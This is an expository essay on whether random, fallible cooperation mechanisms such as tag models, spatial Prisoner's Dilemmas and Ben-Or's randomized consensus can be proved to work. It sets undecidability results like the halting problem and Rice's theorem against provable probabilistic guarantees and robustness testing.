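# Random, Fallible Cooperation Mechanisms: What Can Be Proved About Them and What Robustness Shows

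## What it means for a cooperation mechanism to be random and fallible

A cooperation mechanism is a set of rules for interacting, copying and changing, meant to keep self-interested agents cooperating. The agents may be animals, people or programs. File-sharing networks are a standard engineering case, because everyone gains if everyone uploads, but each user gains a little more by only downloading. Many of these mechanisms are stochastic, meaning they involve random choices, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. They are also fallible, meaning they fail on some runs, or some of the time, even when they operate exactly as designed.

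Randomness and fallibility make a cooperation mechanism hard to rely on. An engineer usually cannot prove from the rules alone that a population will cooperate, and a run in which it did cooperate may just have been lucky. The engineer can instead try the mechanism at many settings, have other people program it from scratch, and rely on it for the time being if it keeps working. Whether that is good enough depends largely on why there was no proof.

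### Why selfish copying spreads defection

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the "sucker" payoff S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the defining condition as T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, because T exceeds R against a cooperator and P exceeds S against a defector. Two players who follow their own interest end up with P each, though both would have preferred R. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Hales's *From Selfish Nodes to Cooperative Networks*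 adds the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

In a common special case, a cooperator gives up an amount c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

Agents in a simulated population play, compare scores and copy whoever did better, without needing to reason about any of this. Suppose a fraction x of them cooperate and partners meet at random. A cooperator averages xR + (1 − x)S and a defector averages xT + (1 − x)P, so the defector's lead is x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S). Since T − R and P − S are both positive, defectors are ahead whatever the value of x. In the cost-and-benefit version, their lead is always c. Copying therefore spreads defection until everyone defects and earns P. Taylor and Nowak likewise conclude that selection favours defectors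 in any well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, unless some further mechanism intervenes.

The copying is often noisy. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) analyses a model in which an agent with payoff π₁ looks at a randomly chosen agent with payoff π₂ and adopts its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(π₁ − π₂))), where β measures how strongly payoffs matter. With β = 1, an agent copies someone who leads by 0.5 about 62% of the time and someone who trails by 0.5 about 38% of the time. Mutation, a small chance of switching to a random strategy, adds more noise. Two runs from the same start will therefore differ, but noise does not sustain cooperation by itself, since the odds still lean towards defection.

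### Tags, and how cooperation comes and goes

One family of mechanisms gets round the problem with tags, which are observable markers that have no effect of their own but that agents use to choose whom to interact with or help. *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting from Skill-Differentiation and Tags* (Edmonds, 2006) compares tags to coloured badges that strangers in a room receive at random and may swap. A few helpers happen to share a tag. They help one another and outscore everyone else, so others copy their behaviour and their tag, and the group grows. Eventually a mutation or a newcomer introduces a free rider, who displays the tag and takes help but gives none. Free riders outscore the helpers around them and multiply until hardly anyone in the group helps. The group then does worse than its rivals and shrinks, and another small group of helpers with a different tag takes its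 place. Cooperation across the population therefore depends on new groups forming fast enough to replace those that free riders ruin. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod popularised the idea in 2001 with a model of donation between agents with similar tags, and Hales applied it to peer-to-peer networks in an algorithm named SLAC.

Collapse is therefore a normal part of how a tag mechanism works. Traulsen and Nowak show a run with 50 agents, b = 1 and c = 0.5, which began with everyone cooperating under a red tag. Red defectors invaded after about 1,200 learning events, or 24 per agent. Cooperation returned under a blue tag at about 4,500 events, and blue defectors invaded at about 6,000. The population cooperated for somewhat less than half of that time.

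In the run that Edmonds describes in most detail, cooperation lasted longer and its failure was more severe. Each agent in his model can gather only one of three foods but needs all three, so it depends on donations. Donations rose to about 60% of the possible occasions by iteration 50, stayed there until iteration 250, collapsed, and began to recover only around iteration 400. At iteration 300, one of the foods had no gatherers left, so no agent could reproduce. The program adds two random newcomers at every iteration, and without them the population would have dropped to zero and stayed there.

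Such cycles also occur without tags. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) find that populations move in and out of cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly. They warn that a simulation has to run long enough for the cycles to appear.

### A two-state example

Strip away the tags, the foods and the individual agents, and suppose that a population is always in one of two states, cooperative or collapsed. In each generation a cooperative population collapses with probability 0.01, and a collapsed one recovers with probability 0.03. In the long run, moves out of the cooperative state must balance moves into it. If p is the long-run share of time spent cooperating, then

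0.01 × p = 0.03 × (1 − p), so p = 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%.

Cooperative spells last 100 generations on average and collapsed ones about 33. The chance that a cooperative population gets through 1,000 generations without a collapse is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000. So the population cooperates most of the time, but the mechanism is almost certain to fail at least once in a run of that length. Over 1,000 generations, the share of generations spent cooperating has a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points across runs, so a share of 60% or 90% in a single run would not be unusual.

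Suppose a second programmer rebuilds the system from a published description that omits some detail, such as whether newcomers arrive from outside, and fills the gap in a way that cuts the probability of recovery from 0.03 to 0.001. The long-run share falls to 0.001 / 0.011, or about 9%. The probability of collapse has not changed, so on average cooperation, once established, lasts as long as before, but a collapse now lasts 1,000 generations. Someone who started both versions in the cooperative state and watched for 100 generations would see average shares of about 81% and 64%, a gap that is easy to attribute to chance after only a few runs.

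The numbers are invented, but Traulsen and Nowak derive something very close to this from an actual tag model. When mutations are rare, the population is nearly always uniform and jumps at random between all-cooperator and all-defector states. Cooperators are the more abundant type in the long run if the combined rate of jumps into cooperative states exceeds the combined rate of jumps out. For large populations in which payoffs affect copying only weakly, that works out as

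b/c > 1 + 2u/v,

where u is the rate of mutations that change an agent's strategy alone and v the rate of mutations that change strategy and tag together.

Stating only that tags and strategies mutate leaves the ratio u/v open, and the condition depends heavily on that ratio. If an agent is equally likely to mutate into any other combination of tag and strategy, the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of tags. With 1,024 tags, almost any benefit larger than the cost satisfies it. A string of ten binary digits also gives 1,024 tags, but if the strategy and each digit mutate separately with probability 0.01, mutations that change both tag and strategy are rare. The threshold for b/c is then about 21.

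### Specification, verification, validation

Some terms from software engineering help describe what went wrong between the two programmers. In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson (2004) describe a standard route to a working system, in which people agree on goals, write a specification that would meet them, and then write a program that meets the specification. A specification states what a system must do or the rules it must follow, and the implementation is the code that carries out the specification. Two programs that fit the same description but differ in a detail it leaves unstated are implementation variants of one mechanism.

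Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that it does what people want in the setting where they use it. Lecture slides from UC Irvine phrase the two as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The IEEE Standards Association likewise separates conformity to requirements from satisfying users' needs. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) blurs the distinction somewhat, because it includes under validation both solving the right problem and satisfying specified requirements, and the latter sounds much like verification. The narrower senses are more useful here. The second programmer's version could pass verification by following every published rule and still be useless to anyone who needs cooperation more than 9% of the time.

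A working hypothesis is a claim that people rely on provisionally, within a stated range, and that further tests could refute. An example is "This program keeps most agents cooperating in at least 70% of generations, for populations of 50 to 500 and mutation rates of 0.001 to 0.01." Edmonds and Bryson treat the intended behaviour of any complex system as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

### Four ways for a proof to be missing

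The complaint that nobody can prove the system will cooperate has at least four meanings, and the two-state example pulls them apart.

The claim that the population will cooperate may be false as stated. If it means that the population will cooperate in every generation, it cannot be proved, because a system with a collapse probability of 0.01 is certain to fail eventually. The weaker claim that the population cooperates 75% of the time in the long run is also about a random, fallible system, and it can be proved in one line.

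Edmonds and Bryson raise a different objection, arguing that no program can determine, for every program and specification, whether the two match. Such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Turing proved that no program can do that. This rules out a method that works in every case, but it allows proofs about particular systems, including the two-state one.

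Sometimes a method for finding the exact answer exists, but the calculation is too large. A population of 100 interchangeable agents, each with one of ten tags and one of two strategies, can have about 5 × 10²¹ different compositions, and an exact treatment needs the probabilities of moving between them. Traulsen and Nowak avoid this calculation by assuming that mutations are rare, which leaves only the 20 populations in which every agent has the same tag and strategy. Where no such shortcut is available, researchers simulate the system instead.

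Finally, the specification may not fix the facts on which the answer depends. The two programmers' versions cooperate 75% and 9% of the time, and each figure can be proved for its own version. Neither can be proved from the published description, because such a proof would have to hold for both versions. A faster computer would not help. For a real example, *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) compares two standard models in which, at each step, one individual dies at random and one reproduces in proportion to its success. A structured population, in which individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, can favour cooperation if the death comes first, but never if the birth comes first. A description that specifies only that births and deaths keep the population size constant fits both models.

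### The views in dispute

Edmonds and Bryson argue that designers of complex multi-agent systems should rely less on formal design and more on experiment, and should publish their code with testable hypotheses and the ranges over which those hypotheses have survived testing. In *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS*, Dignum and Sonenberg replied that Edmonds had exaggerated some of his claims against formal methods, and they pointed to successes of logic in the design of such systems. Mathematicians who study random processes defend proof somewhat differently, by proving statements about probabilities and long-run averages, as Traulsen and Nowak did.

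Another position rests on robustness, the persistence of a result when parameters, details or assumptions change. On this view, a result that holds across many parameter settings and independently written programs is more likely to come from the mechanism than from an incidental feature of one program. Hales and Arteconi (2005) followed this reasoning in *Friends for Free* when they ran their experiments in two independent implementations and checked that the results matched. Critics of robustness arguments reply that programs can agree because they share an unnoticed assumption, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of programs suggests.

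## The argument that no general method can check a system against its specification

Edmonds and Bryson presented their argument in 2004 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, because they suspected that many designers of such systems had never encountered the decades-old theorems behind it. They added a short argument applying the theorems to software specifications, and an example of how simple a group of agents can be with the theorems still applying to it.

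### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops on a given input. Running the program answers this only if it stops. A program still running after a year might stop a minute later or never.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the now-standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Then another program, q, could take the text of any program p and use H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text. The program q would loop forever if H answered yes and halt if H answered no. When given its own text, q would therefore halt exactly when H answered that it would not, so H would be wrong about this case, however H works.

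A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no program answers all of them correctly. Edmonds and Bryson, like most people, credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. The attribution doesn't affect the argument that follows, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in that paper. Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

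### The programming problem and the checking problem

Edmonds and Bryson prove that no program can do either of two jobs in every case. The first, which they call the programming problem, is to turn any formal specification into a program that meets it. The second, the checking problem, is to decide whether a given program meets a given specification, which looks easier because the program already exists. They also assume the Church–Turing thesis, that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step method, so the result covers human procedures too.

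Both proofs start from a limited version of the halting problem. If we number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and do the same for inputs, the limited halting problem for n is to decide whether each of the first n programs halts on each of the first n inputs. The n² yes-or-no answers fit in a table with n rows and n columns, so a program that looks up entries in the correct table solves the limited problem. Such a program exists for every n, even if nobody knows what the entries should be.

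Suppose a translator could turn every specification into a working program. To find out whether program 7 halts on input 12, we could take the larger number, 12, and write the specification "For each of the first 12 programs and each of the first 12 inputs, answer correctly whether the program ever halts." We would then run the program the translator produces and read its answer for program 7 and input 12. The same method works for any pair of numbers, so the translator would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Therefore no such translator exists, even though each of these specifications has a program that meets it.

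A checker would be just as powerful. A 12-by-12 table can be filled with yes and no in 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) ways. We could write a lookup program for each table and submit the programs to the checker one at a time, together with the specification. One of the tables is correct, so the checker must eventually approve a program, and that program would give the answer to the question about program 7. The search would take impractically long, but the halting proof rules out slow methods too.

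Edmonds and Bryson use a construction of Gödel's to show that any language capable of basic arithmetic can express these specifications, so a specification language too weak to express them would have to give up arithmetic. Edmonds argues in the essay *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful* that designers should not give up arithmetic to avoid such results, since multi-agent systems in which numbers play no significant part are hard to find.

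### GASP: agents that only pass tokens

The argument matters to designers of cooperation mechanisms because it applies to simple systems as well as elaborate programs. To show this, Edmonds and Bryson define GASP systems (Giving Agent System with Plans). Each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed list of plans. At every time step, each store grows by one token, and each agent carries out its current plan. A plan consists only of some number of gifts, possibly none, followed by one test. A gift passes one token to a named agent, provided the giver has a token left. The test checks whether a named agent's store is empty, and the result determines which plan comes next.

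These systems can nevertheless compute anything that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute. The proof uses register machines, whose memory is a set of registers that each hold a whole number of any size. These machines need only two types of instruction. One adds 1 to a register. The other subtracts 1 from a register, unless it is already at zero, and jumps to a given instruction if the result is zero.

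A GASP system imitates a register machine by using one agent per register, with the agent's tokens representing the number in the register. It also has a dump agent, which collects unwanted tokens, and an agent whose store stays at zero. Plan 7 of each register agent corresponds to instruction 7 of the program, plan 8 to instruction 8, and so on.

Suppose instruction 7 is "add 1 to register 2". In plan 7, agent 2 makes no gifts, so it keeps the token it has just received. The other register agents each give one token to the dump, so they end up with as many tokens as they started with. All of them then go on to plan 8.

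Subtraction works the same way, except that the agent gives away two tokens. Suppose instruction 8 is "subtract 1 from register 2, and go to instruction 12 if that leaves zero", and that three registers hold 3, 1 and 5.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store at the start of the step | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After the automatic extra token | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Tokens given to the dump | 1 | 2 | 1 |
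| Store at the end of the step | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Every agent now tests agent 2's store, finds it empty and goes to plan 12. (The paper's appendix has the other agents test their own stores here, which would send agents 1 and 3 to plan 9. This looks like a slip, and having everyone test agent 2 repairs it.)

Four GASP agents are enough to imitate any Turing machine, because Marvin Minsky showed that machines with two registers can do so. Edmonds and Bryson mention advice from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that designers should avoid having more than ten agents, making them too complex or letting them communicate too much. A limit of ten agents does not exempt a system from the halting problem. Such a system also does not need a designer who understands it. Edmonds (2004) reports in *Using the Experimental Method to Produce Reliable Self-Organised Systems* that similar agent systems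 of this power can evolve to perform simple tasks.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that the difficulty shown by the halting problem extends to nearly all other properties of programs. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can determine in every case whether a given program has it.

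The proof idea also applies to cooperation. For any program and input, one can build a system whose agents defect while a computer runs the program in the background. If the program halts, the agents switch to a rule known to keep them cooperating. The agents therefore eventually cooperate if and only if the program halts, so a general test for whether agents eventually cooperate would solve the halting problem.

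Edmonds and Bryson state the theorem too broadly, applying it to any collection that includes some GASP machines and excludes others. The machines with exactly four agents form such a collection, and anyone can identify them by counting the agents. The theorem covers what programs compute, not the properties that one can see in how they are written. Designers can therefore require programs to be written in a form that makes their behaviour easy to prove.

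### An undecidable model of cooperation

GASP agents give tokens away, but they have no interests and nothing to gain from defecting. Grim (1997), in *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that the problem also arises in models of cooperation that people actually study.

In Grim's model, players occupy the cells of a grid and play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against their eight neighbours. Each player then adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour outscored it. One run on a 64-by-64 grid began with a random mixture of eight strategies. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, had taken over the whole grid by generation 22. In another run, with the same proportions of the same strategies arranged differently, defecting strategies stayed dominant and the pattern stopped changing after five generations.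 A method that predicted the outcome from the starting arrangement would be useful.

Grim proves that no general method can predict, for every finite arrangement placed in a suitable infinite background, whether a strategy will conquer the field. He finds arrangements of strategies in which a small pattern moves along a line of cells like a pulse along a wire. He builds logic gates from these wires, and computers with expandable memory from the gates. He then attaches a "strategy bomb", a patch of cells that confines one strategy until a pulse arrives and then lets it spread without limit, so that the strategy conquers the field if and only if the computer sends the pulse. A general method for predicting conquest would therefore solve problems about computers that no program can solve in general. The same technique works for other questions, such as whether Tit for Tat will ever die out.

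This is a stronger example of cooperation than GASP because the players compete for payoffs and copy successful players. Grim's strategies are complicated, but Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues get a similar result with plain cooperators and defectors in *Complexity of Spatial Games* (2022). They remove some cells and connections from an infinite grid and show that the remaining players can simulate any Turing machine.

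### "No general procedure" and "no proof in this case"

These theorems all rule out only a general procedure, so they leave room for proofs about particular systems, like the one for the two-state population. Edmonds and Bryson need such proofs themselves. The GASP agent that must stay at zero starts with no tokens, receives one at each step, gives it to the dump and never receives a gift, so its store is empty at the end of every step. This proves how an agent will behave at every future step, in a system with the full power of a Turing machine. The translation from register machines to GASP is also a proof that an infinite family of agent systems does what its designers intended.

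Even a hard case can be proved without a general method for predicting conquest. *Undecidability in the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim's shorter account of the result, describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and sends a pulse if it finds one. If the machine is connected to a strategy bomb, predicting the fate of the players requires settling whether the theorem is true, a question that had occupied mathematicians for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles published a proof of the theorem in 1995, so the bomb never goes off.

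Because the halting problem is unsolvable, there are also limits on what can be proved about programs. Suppose one fixed and reliable set of axioms yielded a proof for every program that never halts. A computer could run any program while also listing all the proofs from those axioms. Eventually it would either see the program stop or find a proof that it never will, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, for any such set of axioms, some programs run forever without the axioms proving it. In *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*, Edmonds makes the corresponding point that nobody will ever prove all the properties of a multi-agent system. That seems right, but an engineer usually needs to prove only a few properties of one system, and the theorem gives no particular reason to think those few are unprovable.

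Unlike the imagined checker, which must handle any program, a designer can also choose a program with its proof in mind. For example, a loop obviously ends if its counter falls by one on each pass and the loop stops when the counter reaches zero. Programmers can build larger systems from parts like this and write down the proof as they go. A computer can then check the finished proof line by line, which is much easier than finding a proof for an arbitrary program.

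This approach works in practice, at least for some kinds of software. Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, points to successes of formal methods in computer circuits, aircraft software and the Mars Rover. In model checking, one of the main techniques, a program systematically examines the states a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. Researchers have also used it on software agents and auctions. But Istrate adds that people who simulate societies have mostly not shared the optimism about formal methods, partly because the existing logics make little use of what sociologists know. The successes show that formal proof can work for interacting programs, but they are weaker evidence about large populations that copy and mutate.

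### The role of infinity

Comparing two finite lookup tables takes only as many steps as there are entries. The impossibility arises because the specification covers whether each program ever halts, so a "no" entry is correct only if the program never does. If it covered only whether each program halts within a million steps, a computer could fill in the table by running each one that long. The appendix to Edmonds and Bryson relies on the fact that halting within a stated time is decidable.

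Adding a time limit changes a claim about cooperation in the same way. "The agents will eventually cooperate" may be undecidable for a broad class of systems, but anyone can check "Starting from this state, with this sequence of random numbers, most agents will cooperate in at least 70% of the first 10,000 generations" by running the program and counting.

GASP's power likewise depends on stores that can grow without limit. If four agents have ten plans each and no store can hold more than 255 tokens, the system has 256⁴ × 10⁴ possible states, or about 4 × 10¹³. Each state determines the next, so the system must eventually revisit a state and repeat itself from then on. Following it until it repeats shows every state it will ever reach. Every physical computer has finite memory, so the undecidability results do not strictly apply to any of them.

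This escape often works only in theory. With twenty such agents instead of four, the number of states rises to about 10⁶⁸. Chatterjee and colleagues study the finite version of their cooperators and defectors, in which n players must start repeating after at most 2ⁿ rounds. They prove that predicting the long-run average number of cooperators is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Chatterjee and colleagues also construct grids on which the pattern takes exponentially long to recur. Grim says that limiting the size of his grid would avoid formal undecidability but leave unmanageable complexity. Edmonds and Bryson mention in a footnote that some finite design problems are infeasible too.

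This is probably the better version of the argument for real systems, but it is less absolute. A hardness result like this concerns the worst cases, and the grids that Chatterjee and colleagues use are circuits they designed to perform computations. A mechanism designed to be easy to analyse could be much more tractable.

### The argument does not concern randomness

GASP is deterministic, so the same stores and plans always lead to the same future. The constructions of Grim and of Chatterjee and colleagues are deterministic too. The computability argument therefore cannot explain why random mechanisms in particular should be hard to prove things about.

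Elsewhere in the paper, Edmonds and Bryson write that many search algorithms are not amenable to formal proof "due to their stochastic nature", and that proofs are unlikely except in artificially simple cases. They offer this as a practical judgement, and neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem supports it. Deterministic systems can be undecidable, and random ones can be easy to analyse, as the two-state population was.

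For finite populations with random copying, the difficulty again tends to be size. The exact probability that a new type takes over is found by solving a set of linear equations, and *Evolutionary dynamics of mutants that modify population structure* notes that the number of equations generally grows exponentially with the population. In *The complexity of evolutionary games on graphs*, Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak (2015) prove that even approximating such probabilities is PSPACE-complete in general.

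### Open systems with many designers

Edmonds and Bryson would probably reply that the point about careful designers does not address the systems they are concerned with. They accept that writing a specification and then implementing it works well in relatively simple, static and analysable situations. But they are concerned with what they call messy systems, which are open to outsiders, change unpredictably and have no single designer. In a file-sharing network, for instance, anyone can connect a modified program, so nobody can choose all the parts to suit a proof, and there may be nobody who has all the code. Restricting agents to provable behaviour can also remove the adaptability that such a setting requires. Edmonds and Bryson therefore propose publishing code with tested hypotheses about its behaviour.

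The general theorems constrain the operator of an open network more than they constrain a single designer. The operator might want a program that inspects each arriving agent, whoever wrote it, and admits only those that will behave well. If "behave well" refers to everything an agent might ever do, Rice's theorem rules out a perfect inspector. The operator could instead admit only agents that arrive with a proof of good behaviour. A program could check those proofs mechanically, but some harmless agents would have no proof to offer. Proofs about individual agents also would not establish that the population keeps cooperating, since that depends on how the agents affect one another.

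So the rejoinder is a good reason to doubt that formal design will be enough for open systems. But it rests mostly on missing code, changing surroundings and divided control, which would be problems even if the halting problem were solvable. It applies much less to a mechanism whose rules are all known and whose population is closed, as in most cooperation models that researchers simulate.

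## The case for proof: what can be established about random mechanisms

When a system's rules are all known and its population is closed, random choices rule out some guarantees, but many others can still be proved. A designer who cannot prove that a population will always cooperate may still be able to prove that it recovers from every collapse with probability 1. Defenders of proof can also point to a problem that a random method provably solves and no deterministic method can.

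### Agreement when a computer may crash

Suppose several computers each start with a bit, 0 or 1, and must all settle on the same bit by exchanging messages. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time. One computer may crash, and the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions. They presented the theorem in 1983 and published it in full in 1985.

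Their proof follows open situations, in which the computers could still decide on either bit. At least one starting situation must be open. The possible starting situations can be arranged in a chain in which neighbours differ in only one computer's bit. If none were open, then somewhere in the chain a situation that always leads to 0 would sit next to one that always leads to 1. If the computer whose bit differs crashes immediately, the others have the same information in both situations, so they decide on the same bit, which is a contradiction.

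Fischer and colleagues then show that, from any open situation, some order of events delivers any chosen message and still leaves the situation open. An unlucky schedule can therefore deliver every message and postpone the decision forever. No computer crashes in that endless run, but the computers still can't wait to hear from everyone, because one of them might have crashed.

Fischer and colleagues suggested ways the problem might still be solved in practice. One was to require a decision only with probability 1.

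### How Ben-Or's coin flips work

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, achieved this by giving each computer a fair coin. His protocol works for N computers if at most t of them crash and t is less than half of N. Each round has two stages:

1. Every computer sends its current bit to all the others and waits for N − t of these reports. If more than N/2 computers reported the same bit, it proposes that bit to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
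2. Every computer waits for N − t proposals. If more than t of them name the same bit, it decides on that bit. If at least one names a bit, it adopts that bit for the next round. If all are blank, it flips its coin and adopts the result.

The coin flips cannot make two computers decide differently. A computer proposes a bit only if a majority reported it. Any two majorities share a member, and each computer reports only one bit, so two computers cannot propose different bits in the same round. If one computer decides on 1 after seeing more than t proposals for it, every other computer misses at most t proposals and therefore sees at least one for 1. The others all adopt 1 and decide on it in the next round.

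Luck affects only how long this takes. Suppose five computers, of which two may crash, start with three 1s and two 0s. Under an unlucky schedule, each computer can receive a mixture of bits with no majority, so all five flip coins. The coins all match with probability 2/32, or 1 in 16, and the computers then decide in the next round. If the coins don't match, the computers try again. Endless runs are still possible, as James Aspnes explains in the survey *Randomized protocols for asynchronous consensus*, but together they have probability zero.

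The full proof is harder than this example suggests, because the schedule may depend on how the coins have landed. In *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, Aguilera and Toueg (2012) gave what they believe is the first complete one, 29 years after the protocol appeared. Earlier proofs assumed that fewer than a third of the computers crash, or that whoever controls the schedule cannot see the coins and messages. Aguilera and Toueg consider the rounds in pairs and show that, whatever the schedule, some lucky outcome of at most 2N coin flips forces agreement. This outcome has a probability of at least 1/2²ᴺ, which is 1 in 1,024 for five computers (N = 5). The chance that the five are still undecided after 10,000 pairs of rounds is therefore below 0.006%.

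That bound is pessimistic, but the protocol can still be slow. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with N, although it stays constant if t grows no faster than the square root of N. Other randomised protocols avoid long waits by stopping after a fixed number of rounds, R, but they fail with probability 1/2ᴿ, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds.

Aguilera and Toueg also studied a version in which all the computers share one coin. If at least a third of the computers may crash, a hostile schedule can keep this version from ever finishing, with probability at least 1/2, even though giving everyone who flips the same result ought to speed up agreement. A description stating only that undecided computers "adopt a random bit" would fit both versions, so it isn't enough to establish the guarantee, which holds only when each computer flips its own coin.

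None of these computers gains anything by breaking the rules. Ben-Or's second protocol tolerates malicious computers if they make up less than a fifth of the total, but the rest still follow their instructions regardless of the consequences for themselves. His work therefore shows that randomness does not rule out guarantees, but it leaves open whether anyone can prove much about agents that copy whoever earns most.

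### A running time for random search

When Edmonds and Bryson remarked that many search algorithms are hard to prove results about because they are stochastic, they were referring to methods closer to copying and mutation. The usual counterexample is a very simple evolutionary algorithm whose goal is a string of n binary digits that are all 1s. It starts with a random string. At each step, it copies the string, flipping each digit with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it has at least as many 1s as the original.

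Suppose that i zeros remain. A step makes progress if it flips one of those zeros and nothing else, which has probability i × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. This is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for progress is at most en/i steps. Adding up the waits for every possible i gives a total of at most

en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 100 digits the bound is about 1,410 steps, although there are more than 10³⁰ possible strings.

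Proof can also show that such an algorithm will fail. Suppose that the string of all 1s still scores best, but every other string scores better the fewer 1s it has. The search then usually ends up at all 0s, and from there it can reach the goal only by flipping every digit in the same step. With 100 digits, this takes 10²⁰⁰ steps on average.

Edmonds and Bryson allowed for proofs in "artificially simple" cases, and they could fairly call this case one of them. The case also lacks what makes cooperation difficult. A helper's payoff depends on the rest of the population, and a free rider does best in a successful group of helpers, whereas a string's score never changes, so the algorithm keeps whatever progress it makes.

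Some guarantees cover agents that react to one another. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) studies two agents that play the same game T times, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each agent begins by following an agreed convention and tracks how much more it would have earned by always choosing the best reply to its partner's past behaviour. If the difference grows too large, it switches from the convention to those best replies.

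Loftin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two such agents fall short of what the convention promises by an average of at most about 2√((2/T) ln(4/δ)). Over 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.06. Such a guarantee is useful for a fallible mechanism because it limits both how often the mechanism fails and how much it falls short when it works.

However, the convention has to be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so two agents that defect in every round satisfy the guarantee. The theorem helps agents coordinate on the better of several equilibria, but it doesn't solve free riding.

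### Checking probabilities by machine

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. The population that was always either cooperative or collapsed is a two-state chain. In probabilistic model checking, a program takes a chain and a question such as "Is the probability of staying cooperative for 100 steps at least 0.95?" and calculates the answer from the transition probabilities. For the two-state population the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the answer is no.

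With more states, the program has to track different routes to collapse. Suppose we add a wavering state, in which free riders have appeared but not yet taken over. At each step, a cooperative population starts to waver with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays cooperative. A wavering population returns to full cooperation with probability 0.5, keeps wavering with probability 0.4 and collapses with probability 0.1.

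The program calculates the chance of avoiding collapse by working backwards from the end. With one step left, a cooperative population is certain to avoid collapse and a wavering one has a 0.9 chance of doing so. With two steps left, a cooperative population's chance is therefore 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998. Repeating this calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Steps left | Chance of avoiding collapse, from cooperative | Chance of avoiding collapse, from wavering |
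|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.843 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Unlike an estimate from repeated simulation, these figures have no sampling error. The same method works for chains with millions of states.

Parametric checking goes further by leaving some of the probabilities as letters. Let m be the probability that a cooperative population starts to waver. If C and W are the average numbers of steps until collapse from the cooperative and wavering states, then

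C = 1/m + W and W = 1 + 0.5C + 0.4W, so C = 6/m + 10.

With m = 0.02, collapse takes 310 steps on average. For an average of at least 1,000 steps, m must be no more than about 0.006. The formula covers every m above zero, not only the values someone has simulated, but it assumes that the other probabilities stay the same.

For some models of cooperation, researchers have found such formulas by hand. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) concerns players who occasionally compare their current action with an alternative and tend to switch if the alternative pays more. In an additive game, the gain from switching doesn't depend on what the others do. If mutation is equally likely in both directions and for all players, the long-run level of cooperation moves linearly toward one half as the mutation rate increases. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where helping lowers a player's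 payoff by a fixed amount, mutation therefore increases cooperation, but never above one half.

### Too many states

The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets larger. A population of 100 interchangeable agents with two strategies and one tag has 101 possible compositions. With two tags it has 176,851, which a computer can handle easily, and with three it has about 97 million. Five tags give about 4.3 × 10¹², and the ten tags of the earlier example give 4.9 × 10²¹.

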